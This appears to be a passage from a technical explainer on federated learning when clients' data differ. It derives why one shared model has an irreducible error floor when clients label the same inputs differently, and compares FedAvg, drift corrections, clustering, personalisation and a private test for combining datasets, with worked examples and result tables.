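# When clients label the same data differently: why one shared model fails, and when clustering or personalisation restores accuracy

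## Federated training and the ways clients' data can differ

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without pooling the data. A central server sends a model to the clients, and each client improves it on its own examples and sends back only the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photographs and typed text on a phone are private and bulky. Google has since used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple in the iOS 13 keyboard.

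*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this cross-device setting, which can involve up to ten billion phones or sensors, from a cross-silo setting, in which two to a hundred organisations cooperate. A phone will probably join only one round of training and store nothing from it, whereas a hospital can join every round and keep its own model.

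Federated training usually produces one global model, a single set of parameters that every client uses. Its accuracy across clients depends on how their data differ, and some differences reduce accuracy far more than others.

### One round of federated averaging

Suppose there are $N$ clients. Client $i$ holds a dataset $D_i$ of $n_i$ examples, each an input $x$ (a picture, say) with a label $y$ (what the picture shows), and all clients together hold $n$. A loss $\ell(x,y;w)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $w$ predicts $y$ from $x$. Training looks for the $w$ that minimises

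$$f(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i}{n}F_i(w),\qquad F_i(w)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\ell(x,y;w).$$

Here $F_i$ is client $i$'s average loss, and $f$ weights each client by its share of the data, so a client with a thousand examples counts ten times as much as one with a hundred. This makes $f$ equal to the average loss over the pooled dataset, although the clients never pool their data.

The standard algorithm for this, by McMahan and colleagues, is federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round runs as follows.

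1. The server picks a random set $S$ of available clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current parameters $w_t$.
3. Each client splits its data into batches of size $B$ and takes one gradient step per batch, a small change to the parameters that lowers the loss on that batch. It goes through its whole dataset $E$ times.
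4. Each client returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^i$, and the server averages them, weighting each client by its number of examples: $w_{t+1}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{n_i}{n_S}\,w_{t+1}^i$, where $n_S$ is the number of examples in $S$.
5. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

If every client takes part and takes one step of size $\eta$ on all its data, the round is ordinary gradient descent on $f$, because the weighted average of $w-\eta\nabla F_i(w)$ is $w-\eta\nabla f(w)$. This equivalence no longer holds when clients take more local steps. Each client then moves towards the minimum of its own $F_i$ before the server averages, and if the clients' data differ, those minima lie in different places.

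The extra local steps save communication, which is scarce on phones. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. With evenly shuffled data, this took 626 rounds with one local step per round and 20 rounds with 300. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same change cut the number of rounds from 483 to 229. The uneven data reduced the saving in rounds from a factor of 31 to a factor of two, but the model still reached 99% because every client labelled the digits the same way.

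Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a poor model. In the same work, two digit-recognition networks trained on separate samples of 600 images had a very poor average when they started from different random parameters, but the average beat both networks when they started from the same ones. FedAvg stays close to the second case because it starts every client from the same parameters $w_t$ in each round.

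### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write $P_i(x,y)$ for the probability that an example on client $i$ has input $x$ and label $y$. It factors in two directions:

$$P_i(x,y)=P_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x)=P_i(y)\,P_i(x\mid y).$$

The left-hand product describes drawing an input and then its label, and the right-hand product describes drawing a label according to its frequency and then an input with that label. Clients can differ in any of these factors.

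Under covariate shift, $P_i(x)$ varies between clients while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, if one person writes with a thick marker and another with a fine pencil, their strokes look different, but everybody still agrees on which letters they wrote.

Under label shift, $P_i(y)$ varies across clients while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroos, which are photographed in Australia but elsewhere mostly in zoos. They look the same in both settings but appear less often in photographs taken outside Australia.

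Under concept shift, $P_i(y\mid x)$ varies between clients. This conditional distribution is the client's labelling rule, meaning how often the client attaches each label to a given input. For example, one clinic may code a scan of a small nodule as benign and another may code the same scan as suspicious, because their guidelines set different size limits. Personal taste has the same effect when two users respond differently to the same message or half-typed sentence.

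Avent and colleagues think a single global model may be adequate for covariate shift, because there is one labelling rule to learn and each client's data covers a different part of it. If two clinics label the same scan differently, however, a model that isn't told which clinic sent the scan must give both the same answer. That answer is wrong for one of them, which leaves a minimum error that more training cannot remove.

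Label shift sits between the two. By Bayes' rule, $P_i(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $P_i(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, so a change in label frequencies also changes the labelling rule wherever the input is ambiguous. For example, if 1s and 7s are equally likely to produce a particular smudged stroke, a client that sees nine 1s for every 7 should give it a 0.9 probability of being a 1, while a client with the opposite ratio should give it 0.1. Both should still label a clean 7 as a 7. The clients therefore disagree only on ambiguous inputs, which are rare in tidy image datasets.

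Papers define concept shift differently, which can confuse anyone comparing their results. Avent and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$ and call a change in $P(x\mid y)$ "concept drift". Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods*, call a change in $P(y\mid x)$ concept shift "on labels" and a change in $P(x\mid y)$ concept shift "on features". Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX*, also use the term for both. Guo, Tang and Lin (2023), in *FedRC*, count a change in $P(x\mid y)$ as a feature shift, because one decision boundary still suits every client as long as no input carries two labels. This distinction is more useful for deciding whether clients can share a model, so concept shift here always means a change in $P(y\mid x)$.

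### The options

Five arrangements compete for clients whose data differ.

- One global model serves every client, as in FedAvg.
- A small number $K$ of models serves $K$ clusters of clients, and each client uses exactly one of them (hard clustering).
- Each client blends the predictions of $K$ models, with weights of its own that add up to one (soft clustering).
- Each client ends with its own parameters, built partly from what others learned, for instance by fine-tuning a shared model on its own data (personalisation).
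- Each client trains alone and exchanges nothing (purely local training).

### How experiments manufacture each shift

Most public datasets are not divided by client, so researchers split one among simulated clients and alter the clients' data. They usually use MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each of which has ten classes.

To simulate label shift, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks. Most later work uses a softer method, the Dirichlet split, which divides the labels among clients using random proportions that add up to one, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the unevenness. When $\alpha$ is near zero, almost all of a client's examples share one or two labels, and as it grows, each client's mix approaches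 that of the full dataset. Guo and colleagues use $\alpha = 1.0$ for their image experiments and 0.1, which gives a more uneven split, for two tabular datasets.

Experimenters simulate covariate shift by altering the images and leaving the labels unchanged. Guo and colleagues corrupt some clients' images at a random severity from one to five, following CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of blurs, noise and weather effects. Ben Ali and colleagues make the strokes in their images thinner or thicker. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) includes a version in which all clients sort images into the same broad classes but see different subclasses. Rotation is the most common method and the hardest to classify. The 2026 paper treats it as covariate shift, while Ben Ali and colleagues treat it as concept shift on features. Rotating digits involves some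 of each, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

Experimenters simulate concept shift by changing the labels. Ben Ali and colleagues form six groups of clients, each of which swaps one pair of labels, such as 1 with 7 or 3 with 8. In Guo and colleagues' setup, half of the clients keep the true label $y$. On the ten-class datasets, a quarter use $9-y$ and a quarter use $y+1$, with 9 becoming 0. They also apply corruptions and a Dirichlet split, so all three shifts occur at once. The 2026 paper has a less artificial variant, in which one group of clients labels digits as odd or even and another labels the same digits as below or above five.

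Ben Ali and colleagues tested how much each recipe hurts a single model. They gave 48 clients 100 pictures per label and trained a small network with one hidden layer. They compared a FedAvg model with an "oracle", a separate model for each group that they trained centrally on that group's data.

| Recipe | MNIST, one global model | MNIST, oracle per group | Fashion-MNIST, one global model | Fashion-MNIST, oracle per group |
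|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels swapped (six groups) | 75.2% | 92.2% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| Images rotated (four groups) | 81.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% | 84.0% |
| Strokes thinned or thickened (three groups) | 87.9% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| Eight of ten labels made rare (four groups) | 91.7% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 88.0% |

Swapped labels lower the global model's accuracy by 15 to 17 points, while changes in stroke or label frequency lower it by one to three and a half. The loss from swapped labels is mostly due to conflicts between the groups' labels. Four of the six groups relabel the 7, each in its own way, and eight other digits are each relabelled by one group, so a single model that recognised every digit perfectly would still match only 80% of the labels. Rotation also lowers accuracy, but it creates no such conflict except between upside-down 6s and 9s. One model could in principle learn all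 four orientations, and a larger network might close much of the gap. A global model can therefore do poorly in practice even when clients differ only by covariate shift.

These recipes also make clients differ more neatly than they do in practice. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2025) tabulates clustering methods and how they were tested. Nine were tested on differing labelling rules created by swapping image labels, and only one on film ratings, where people really do disagree. Swapping labels creates a few distinct groups, and all clients in a group follow the same labelling rule. In contrast, two clinics that differ over borderline nodules still agree on most scans, and a third may side with one on some nodules and with the other on others.

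### Local accuracy and held-out-client accuracy

Experiments also differ in which clients they test on, and this choice can reverse the ranking of methods. Local accuracy is measured on data from the same distribution as each client's training data. Held-out-client accuracy is measured on clients that took no part in training, have equal numbers of every label, and follow the same labelling rules as the training clients. Guo and colleagues report both, using three held-out clients, one for each of their labelling rules.

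On CIFAR-10, purely local training reached 82.7% local accuracy and 10.6% accuracy on held-out clients, while FedAvg reached 30.3% and 30.5%. Among the twelve methods compared, FedAvg ranked last on local accuracy and fifth on held-out clients. Purely local training ranked near the top on local accuracy and near the bottom on held-out clients. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, local training again did better than FedAvg on local accuracy (86.6% against 12.7%) and worse on held-out clients (1.0% against 10.5%).

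This happens because a model can score well on a skewed client by favouring its common classes. If 80% of a client's pictures show cats, a model that always answers "cat" scores 80% there but 10% on a test with ten equally common classes. Local training also never encounters conflicting labels, because each client labels its own data consistently. FedAvg trains on every class and every labelling rule, so it learns general features of pictures but has to compromise on their labels. The mix of rules also differs between the two tests. A global model that learned the majority rule perfectly would be right for half of the participating clients and one of the three held-out clients.

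The held-out figures for local training measure the average of all the local models, because Guo and colleagues test that average when a method produces no global model. Purely local models drift apart throughout training without restarting from a shared model, and here many of them also learn contradictory labels, so their average can be far worse than any one of them. The average scores 10.6%, which is what guessing would give. A single client's model given to a newcomer would probably still do badly, since it has hardly seen some of the classes, but how badly is unclear.

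The right measure of accuracy depends on how the model will be used. A phone keyboard serves its owner, so local accuracy is the right test. A hospital network should care more about held-out accuracy if it passes its model to a newly opened clinic or if its mix of patients changes with the season. If there are several models, the new clinic must also find out which one follows its own coding habits, and Guo and colleagues' method needs some labelled examples from the clinic to do this.

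## Why no single model fits clients who disagree

When groups of clients label the same input differently, a single model makes errors that a separate model for each group would avoid. The error floor is the smallest extra error that any single model can achieve.

### Deriving the error floor

Let $f_g(x)$ be the average label that group $g$ gives input $x$. If clinics label benign scans 0 and suspicious scans 1, $f_g(x)$ is the share of cases in which the clinics in group $g$ call scan $x$ suspicious, so $f_g$ fully describes the group's labelling rule. Let $P(g\mid x)$ be the probability that an example with input $x$ comes from group $g$. The model predicts $h(x)$, and its squared loss on an example with label $y$ is $(h(x)-y)^2$.

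Labels scatter around $f_g(x)$ even within one group. This scatter adds the same amount to every model's loss, so it has no bearing on which model is best. The rest of the loss at input $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_g P(g\mid x)\,\big(h(x)-f_g(x)\big)^2=\big(h(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2+\sum_g P(g\mid x)\,\big(f_g(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f(x)=\sum_g P(g\mid x)f_g(x)$ is the groups' average label for $x$, weighted by how likely each group is to have supplied it. Only the part $(h(x)-\bar f(x))^2$ depends on the model, and it vanishes when $h(x)=\bar f(x)$. The best single predictor is therefore the weighted average $\bar f$. The sum that remains is the variance of $f_g(x)$ across groups, and its average over all inputs is the floor:

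$$\text{error floor}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(f_g(x)\mid x\big)\big].$$

With two groups, and $p$ for the probability that $x$ comes from group 1, the variance at $x$ is $p(1-p)\,(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2$. It is zero if the groups agree about $x$. It is also zero if only one group has inputs like $x$, because $p$ is then 0 or 1 and the model can follow that group's rule. For a given disagreement, the variance is largest when $x$ is equally likely to come from either group.

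The formula does not depend on the number of examples, training rounds or parameters, so increasing any of them does not change the floor. In *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated clients whose labelling rules diverge at round 100. FedAvg's accuracy dropped quickly and did not return to its earlier level despite further training.

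The closest published result comes from research on fairness. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is not allowed to use a sensitive attribute such as a patient's sex. They compared the best classifier that ignores the group with the best separate classifier for each group, and judged both by the group they serve worse. Under squared loss, the gap equals the expected variance above, calculated at the group sizes that make it largest. They stress that neither more samples nor another type of model can close the gap.

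### A worked example

Suppose two groups of clinics label scans as benign or suspicious. Group A supplies 70% of the scans and group B 30%, and both see the same kinds of scan. They agree on 60% of scans and give opposite labels to the other 40%.

On a disputed scan, the best predictor under squared loss gives A's label a probability of 0.7. The variance there is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, so the floor is $0.4\times0.21=0.084$. If the model has to commit to one label, it does best to choose A's label on every disputed scan. It then makes no errors on A's scans and errs on all of B's disputed ones:

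$$0.3\times0.4=12\%\text{ of all scans},\qquad 0\%\text{ for A},\qquad 40\%\text{ for B}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove the same rule for groups that see identical inputs. The lowest average error equals the minority's share multiplied by the rate of disagreement.

Training could instead protect the worse-served group. If the model gives A's label on half of the disputed scans and B's on the other half, each group has a 20% error rate, the lowest possible for the worse-served group. The overall error rises from 12% to 20%, because the model now disagrees with the larger group's labels on a fifth of its scans. FedAvg favours A because it weights clients by how much data they hold.

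The error floor falls if the scans contain clues to which group they came from. For example, B's clinics might mostly use a different brand of scanner, so that each disputed scan identifies its group with 90% certainty. A model that applies the likelier group's guideline is then wrong on one disputed scan in ten, which is $0.4\times0.1=4\%$ of all scans. Most of these errors still fall on group B, affecting 10% of its scans and 1.4% of A's, because three quarters of the disputed scans look as if they came from A. The improvement also depends on the two groups continuing to use different scanners. If an A clinic buys B's scanner, the model will start applying the wrong guideline there.

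The same count works for more than two groups, with the model choosing the label with the most support. For the six groups that each swapped a pair of digits, it gives an error of at least 20%. With two labels, the worst case is two equally large clients who always give opposite labels. *Global Layers* (2023) notes that a single model then learns to give both labels equal probability, which is wrong for both clients.

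### Clients who see different inputs but agree on labels

Under covariate shift, the variance of $f_g(x)$ is zero at every input, so there is no error floor and the best single model can do well. Training it quickly may still need a special method, according to *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2022).

However, this assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the shared rule. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) illustrates the problem with a federated version of XOR, a classic puzzle for simple classifiers. Four points lie at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label. One group of clients might hold the two lower corners and the other the two upper ones. A linear model, which separates the labels with a straight line, can classify either group's two points correctly but at most three of all four,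 even though the clients never contradict each other. A model that can draw a curved boundary can classify all four correctly.

Wang and colleagues work out a similar case with inputs on a line. One group's inputs cluster around $-\mu$, and it labels inputs above $-\mu$ positive. The other group's inputs cluster around $+\mu$, and it labels inputs below $+\mu$ positive. A model with a single cut-off mislabels at least half of one group's inputs, however far apart the clusters are. A model that can label an interval as positive can use the interval from $-\mu$ to $+\mu$, and its error then approaches zero as the clusters move apart. The two groups' rules disagree over much of the line, but almost always in places where only one of the groups has inputs.

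They also show that, for neural networks with one hidden layer, the loss from sharing a network is at most the sum of two terms. One term shrinks to zero as the groups' inputs stop overlapping, and the other falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden neurons. A larger network can therefore reduce the loss caused by limited capacity, but not the loss caused by contradictory labels on shared inputs.

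Capacity matters in federated learning because phones often cannot run large models. Sattler and colleagues give the example of next-word prediction for teenagers and elderly people, whose messages have different statistics. A small shared network may have to compromise between the two groups. If a larger shared network is as accurate as separate models, capacity was the cause. If it is still less accurate, contradictory labels are the more likely cause, although poor training can have the same effect.

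### Congruent and incongruent clients

Sattler and colleagues cover both causes with one definition. They call a set of clients congruent if a single set of parameters $\theta^*$ minimises every client's expected loss, at least compared with nearby parameters, and incongruent otherwise. The definition depends on the model and the loss as well as the data. For example, the XOR clients are incongruent for a linear model but congruent for a sufficiently flexible one.

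When clients label the same input differently, no single model can fit them all, however flexible it is. In an example from Sattler and colleagues, clients train a classifier to judge whether faces are attractive. Half of the clients like glasses and the other half do not, so a single model cannot correctly predict both halves' judgements of a person with glasses.

This incongruence is visible in the gradients. Suppose there are two groups with expected losses $R_1$ and $R_2$, which hold shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the data. FedAvg aims to minimise $F=a_1R_1+a_2R_2$. At a stationary point $\theta^*$, where the gradient of $F$ is zero and training has nothing left to gain from small changes,

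$$a_1\nabla R_1(\theta^*)+a_2\nabla R_2(\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla R_1(\theta^*)=-\frac{a_2}{a_1}\nabla R_2(\theta^*).$$

Either both gradients are zero, and the model suits both groups, or both are non-zero and point in opposite directions. In the second case, changing the parameters to lower one group's loss raises the other's.

Suppose groups A and B label the same scan differently, and their losses have weights 0.7 and 0.3. Let the model's single parameter $w$ be the predicted probability of A's label, so that A's loss is $(w-1)^2$ and B's is $w^2$. The weighted average loss is lowest at $w=0.7$, where A's gradient is $2(0.7-1)=-0.6$ and B's is $2(0.7)=1.4$. After weighting, these become $-0.42$ and $+0.42$ and cancel. The smaller group, B, has the larger gradient because $w=0.7$ is further from its label than from A's.

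The average loss of a model in this position has converged to a poor value. *Global Layers* less accurately describes the model as failing to converge, since its gradient updates tend to cancel. The server's updates shrink towards zero, so anyone monitoring only the average would conclude that training has succeeded.

Sattler and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two clients over 1,000 rounds. In the congruent version, one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. In the incongruent version, both held random samples of the digits but had different pairs of labels swapped. The averaged update shrank towards zero in both versions. The larger of the two clients' own updates also shrank in the congruent version, but in the incongruent version it levelled off and then grew. Clients with very different data can therefore still be congruent, since one model could fit both clients in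 the first version even though they had no digit in common.

With three or more groups, the weighted gradients must still add up to zero, but no two need be exactly opposite. For example, the gradients of three equally large groups could be at 120 degrees to one another. Their directions still carry information about which clients agree, and Sattler and colleagues use them to split clients into clusters.

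### Client drift

The argument above assumes that FedAvg reaches a stationary point of the average loss. With several local steps per round, it generally stops somewhere else, which adds a separate error. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls the cause client drift. Local steps pull the clients towards different minima, so the averaged model moves towards the average of those minima, which may differ from the minimum of the average loss.

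Two equally weighted clients with a single parameter $w$ show the difference. Let their losses be

$$F_1(w)=\tfrac12w^2,\qquad F_2(w)=\tfrac92(w-1)^2.$$

Client 1 prefers $w=0$ and client 2 prefers $w=1$. The average loss is lowest at $w=0.9$, because client 2's loss rises nine times as steeply, and its value there is 0.225. No choice of $w$ does better. FedAvg with a step size of 0.1 ends at different points, depending on the number of local steps:

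| Local steps per round | Where FedAvg settles | Average loss | Loss due to disagreement | Loss due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.442 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.400 |

After ten steps, client 2 has moved almost all the way to 1, while client 1 has covered only 65% of the distance to 0. After very many steps, both have reached these values, and the server averages 0 and 1. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves more generally that, for quadratic losses, repeated rounds converge to a fixed point that solves a reweighted problem, with weights that depend on the step size and the number of local steps.

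For more general losses, *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) finds that FedAvg settles in a neighbourhood of the optimum that grows with the differences between clients and the number of local steps. Random batches add another bias, which appears even if all clients have identical data but disappears if the losses are quadratic.

More rounds and smaller steps can reduce the error from drift, but not the error floor. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that drift can slow FedAvg even if every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. In their worst case, the gap between FedAvg's loss and the best single model's loss after $R$ rounds is at least proportional to $G^2/R^2$, where $G$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. They also prove that, with suitable step sizes, FedAvg can bring this gap as close to zero as desired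 on convex losses. The floor would still remain, because it is part of the best single model's loss.

Two well-known methods reduce drift. FedProx, by Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, changes what each client minimises in round $t$ to

$$F_i(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2.$$

The added term penalises clients for moving far from the global model $w_t$. In the two-client example, $\mu=10$ moves the end point from 0.50 to 0.84 and reduces the average loss from 0.625 to 0.234, even if each client fully minimises its modified loss. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in highly heterogeneous settings, so drift can be a large part of FedAvg's error. But FedProx still aims to minimise the same weighted average of client losses, which cannot go below 0.225 in the example.

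SCAFFOLD corrects each local step so that it approximates a step on the average loss. The server keeps an estimate $c$ of the average gradient, and each client keeps an estimate $c_i$ of its own. Each client then replaces its gradient $g_i$ with $g_i-c_i+c$. In the example, the clients' gradients at $w=0.9$ are 0.9 and $-0.9$. SCAFFOLD subtracts each client's gradient, so neither client moves away from 0.9.

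*Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) gives the general form of this correction as a term added to each client's gradient. The term's ideal value is minus the client's gradient at the global optimum. For incongruent clients, that gradient is non-zero and marks their disagreement. SCAFFOLD cancels the pull of each client's preference, so the model reaches the best compromise sooner, but each client still has to use that compromise.

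The floor and drift can also occur separately. On a disputed scan, both groups' losses have the same curvature, so if all clients take the same number of steps, the average converges to 0.7 however many steps they take. Drift then adds nothing to the floor of 0.084. Congruent clients can have drift without a floor. Every client's gradient is zero at their shared optimum, so local steps do not move the model away from it, but drift can slow the approach. McMahan and colleagues' two-digit clients, for example, needed extra rounds but still reached the target accuracy.

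### Pooling the data and identifying the group

Federated training has the same objective as training on the pooled dataset, so lifting privacy restrictions and collecting all the data on one server would leave the floor unchanged. Central training eliminates drift and the need to save communication, but if the records do not include their source group, the model is still trained on identical scans with opposite labels.

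Adding the group $g$ to the input removes the error caused by this disagreement, because a model can then set $h(x,g)=f_g(x)$, which has no variance once $g$ is known. One set of parameters can then serve everyone, provided the model can use the group identifier flexibly. Wang and colleagues mention a logistic classifier that adds a constant for one of the groups and shares all its other parameters. This classifier can make its predictions more favourable for one group on every input, but it cannot make glasses count in a person's favour for half the clients and against them for the other half. That requires the identifier to change how the model uses the rest of the input.

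*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* comes close to directly testing whether one model can fit clients who disagree. Each group of clients applied its own random permutation to the ten MNIST labels. FedAvg scored 49.5% with two groups and 33.2% with three, close to the one half and one third expected from a model that fits only one group. A single network that also received a vector of 32 numbers describing the client's data scored 99.2% and 99.1%. Separate models for each group scored 99.2% and 98.8%.

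The experiment trained this network centrally on pooled data, so its success comes from the extra input and is little evidence of how it would perform in federated rounds. On five groups of CIFAR-10 photographs, the same approach reached 78.8% accuracy, against 72.8% for separate models, probably because the single network learned what the groups had in common from all their data.

The 32 numbers are the largest eigenvalues from a principal component analysis of a client's images and labels, which measure the variation along the main directions in its data. Renaming the labels only reorders some columns of the data and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Two groups with the same images and permuted labels therefore have the same expected vector of eigenvalues, and their clients' vectors differ only because each client holds a different sample of images. The network probably learned to recognise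 individual clients from these chance differences and memorised each one's labelling rule. That is enough to remove the floor for clients in the training data, but a new client's vector would not indicate which permutation it uses.

### Testing two datasets before combining them

In practice, two organisations rarely know in advance whether their labelling rules conflict. Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Combine Our Data?*, propose a test for two parties, Alice and Bob, who hold datasets $S_A$ and $S_B$ and have agreed on a class $\mathcal H$ of possible classifiers. The test uses the minimum joint error, the number of mistakes that the best single classifier in the class makes on both datasets together:

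$$\operatorname{opt}_{\mathcal H}(S_A,S_B)=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in S_A\cup S_B}\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}.$$

If it is zero, one classifier fits both datasets and the parties can go ahead. If it is at least some threshold $t$, they should reconsider. The test has no guarantee for values in between.

Haghifam and colleagues give the example of spam. Alice marks unsolicited advertising as spam, while Bob marks only fraudulent or malicious messages. If both receive similar emails, a large joint error means that their labelling practices conflict. If their emails differ, the error could also come from a model class that is too simple or from biased selection. Selection may be biased if, for example, a screening clinic holds data mostly on patients it did not refer, and a diagnostic centre holds data only on referred patients. Depending on the cause, the parties may need to relabel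 data, correct the selection, choose a richer model class or train separately.

The count can also overstate disagreement, because it includes mistakes that the best classifier would make on Alice's or Bob's data alone, for instance because of careless labelling. The parties should therefore compare it with their separate minimum errors. It can understate disagreement if no input appears in both datasets, because a very flexible classifier can then memorise every label, contradictions included, and reach zero errors. The floor would reappear on new data, so the test needs a class of classifiers that is simple relative to the number of records.

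Computing the joint error exactly is easy if the parties exchange their data, but they usually want to decide before doing so. Haghifam and colleagues require differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence what the other party sees. Replacing one of Alice's records may change the probability of anything Bob sees by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the same limit applies to Bob's records and what Alice sees. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but a larger $t$, because the noise that hides individual records also hides small conflicts.

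A trusted third party could hold both datasets and publish the joint error with random noise of size about $1/\varepsilon$. One record changes the joint error by at most one, so this noise is enough, and $t$ need only be of order $1/\varepsilon$ for any class of classifiers. Without a third party, the price depends on the class and on the number $m$ of possible inputs:

| Class of classifiers | Smallest $t$ achieved, up to constants | Smallest $t$ possible, up to constants |
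|---|---|---|
| Any class, with a trusted third party | $1/\varepsilon$ | not given |
| Thresholds: positive at or above a cut-off on a line | $\frac{\log\log m}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{\log\log m}{\varepsilon}$ | $\frac{\log\log m}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Halfspaces: positive on one side of a plane in $d$ dimensions | $\frac{d^2\log m}{\varepsilon}(d+\log\log m)$ | $\frac{d\log(m/d)}{\varepsilon}$, for some sets of inputs and large datasets |

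Thresholds need few examples because the test only compares positions on a line. Suppose Alice holds only negative examples and Bob only positive ones. A threshold fits both if all of Alice's points lie below all of Bob's, so Alice needs only her highest $t/2$ points and Bob his lowest $t/2$. To compare the two blocks, they write positions as binary numbers with about $\log m$ digits and look for the digit at which the blocks separate. A binary search over the digits takes about $\log\log m$ steps, and each step uses some of the privacy allowance. Without this back-and-forth, $t$ would have to be of order $\log m/\varepsilon$.

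For halfspaces, the parties start with up to $m^d$ candidate classifiers and discard a constant fraction of them in each of about $d\log m$ rounds, without revealing which records rule a candidate out. Privately choosing what to discard adds another factor of $d$, and so does going from each party's own mistakes to their joint mistakes.

With $\varepsilon=1$, about four billion possible inputs ($m=2^{32}$) and constant factors ignored, the lower bound for thresholds is about 5 mistakes. For halfspaces in ten dimensions, the lower bound is about 290 mistakes, and the protocol of Haghifam and colleagues needs about 48,000. If the two datasets are equally large and contain the same kinds of input, but the parties give opposite labels to 40% of them, the error floor is 20%, so 48,000 mistakes correspond to about 240,000 pooled records.

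The required $t$ does not grow with the size of the datasets, so larger datasets let the parties detect a smaller rate of conflict. For thresholds, Alice and Bob can also test whether a shared classifier exists with far less data than they would need to learn one, because learning a threshold privately takes on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon$ samples, even with a trusted third party.

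## How much disagreement and how much data decide between shared and separate models

Separate models avoid the error floor, but each has less data to learn from. A model trained on 20 examples depends heavily on which 20 the client collected, and the error this causes is called variance. A shared model has little variance because it averages over everyone's examples, but the clients' disagreement causes another kind of error, called bias.

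Variance from small local datasets can reduce accuracy as much as disagreement between clients can. In an experiment in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, the accuracy of purely local training fell from 76.7% to 44.6% as the data per client shrank by a factor of 20.

### One hundred clients estimating a mean

Suppose 100 clients each want to estimate one number, such as the average score their users would give a certain message. Each client holds 20 scores, which scatter around its true average with variance 1. Half the clients have a true average of $+\delta$ and the other half $-\delta$. An estimate's error is its expected squared distance from the client's true average.

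- A client that works alone averages its own 20 scores. Its error is $1/20=0.05$, whatever $\delta$ is.
- The global mean averages all 2,000 scores. It lies near 0, so it misses every client's true average by about $\delta$, and its error is $\delta^2+1/2000=\delta^2+0.0005$. The $\delta^2$ is the error floor.
- If the clients know their groups, each group averages its own 1,000 scores, with an error of $1/1000=0.001$.

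The global and local errors are equal at $\delta^2=0.0495$. Below that value, one shared estimate has lower error because the clients' disagreement adds less error than the noise in 20 scores. The table also includes two estimates that the following subsections explain.

| Estimate | $\delta^2=0.01$ | $\delta^2=0.05$ | $\delta^2=0.2$ | $\delta^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.201 | 1.001 |
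| Local mean | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best mixture of local and global mean | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Groups guessed from each client's own mean | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Groups known | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

### The threshold theorem

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove that a similar threshold holds for a broad class of models. Write $m$ for the number of clients and $N$ for the number of examples they hold in total ($N$ counted clients in the formula for FedAvg). Let $w_\star^{(i)}$ be the parameters that suit client $i$ best. The heterogeneity $R^2$ is the average squared distance of these parameters from their centre:

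$$R^2=\min_w\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{n_i}{N}\,\lVert w_\star^{(i)}-w\rVert^2.$$

In the example, $R^2=\delta^2$. Like the error floor, $R^2$ is zero under covariate shift if the model can represent the shared labelling rule.

A client's excess risk is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of its own best model. Chen and colleagues bound the average excess risk as follows, leaving out constant factors:

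| Method | Average excess risk |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | at most $1/N+R^2$ |
| Purely local training | at most $m/N$ |
| Any method, in the worst case | at least $1/N+\min(R^2,\,m/N)$ |

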